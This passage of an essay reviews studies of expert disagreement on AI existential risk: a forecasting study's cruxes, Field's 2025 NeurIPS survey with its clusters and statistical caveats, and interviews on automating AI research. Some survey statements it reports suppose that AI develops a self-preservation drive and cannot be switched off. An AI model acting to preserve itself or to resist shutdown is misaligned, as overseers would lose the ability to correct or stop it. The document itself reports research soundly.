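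The institute also found that the groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned were more willing to rely on such arguments. Soares had suspected a similar difference between Yudkowsky and Ngo, though Ngo would probably have belonged to the concerned group.

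Another strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This fits the idea that people adopt the views of those around them, but the institute thought it more likely that participants would see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

### Two clusters among AI researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a pattern closer to the popular picture of two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than one in ten worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

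Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that it won't have goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Field suggests that some disagreements about safety come from different ideas of what AI is. If so, those ideas could be a root crux, though correlations across people can't confirm it.

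The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one may account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

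The safety researchers stood out on only some statements. They disagreed strongly that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, averaging 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. The two groups were closer on whether advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, with safety researchers averaging 3.71 and academics 3.35. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

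Samples like Field's can make views look more bundled than they were in 2021, when nearly everyone in the debate took the risk seriously. Suppose eight worried people answer two questions, with two people giving each combination of yes and no, so that their answers are unrelated. Now add eight people who see no danger and answer no to both. Half of those who say yes to one question will say yes to the other, but only a sixth of those who say no will. This pattern comes entirely from the people who see no danger, so it can't be used to judge whether views go together among the worried.

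The belief that existing methods could produce AGI seems to relate to worry differently in the two samples. In 2021 Yudkowsky was the most pessimistic participant, and he thought AI still lacked an important idea. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were the most likely to hold this belief, with an average of 3.57 against 2.40 for academics, who were much less worried.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar pattern when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people, whom they found through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that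 automates AI research, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Most of those who worried little about such AI were academics.

Many academics shared Yudkowsky's belief that AI needs a new idea, but not his alarm. If AI can't become dangerous without a breakthrough, the danger may be far away, though a breakthrough could also bring a sudden jump in capability.

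Interview participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did. Company researchers described regular discussions of self-improving AI, encouraged by their leaders, whereas one academic said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Colleagues may therefore adopt each other's views, but some of the company researchers said that believers also leave universities to join the companies, so shared views could come from recruitment as much as from persuasion.

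People who worked at the same kind of company still disagreed about takeoff. One company researcher expected AI to improve itself once it passed certain thresholds, such as being able to judge its own answers, and compared what would follow to an event horizon. Another thought AI was already contributing to its own development and expected much more gradual change.
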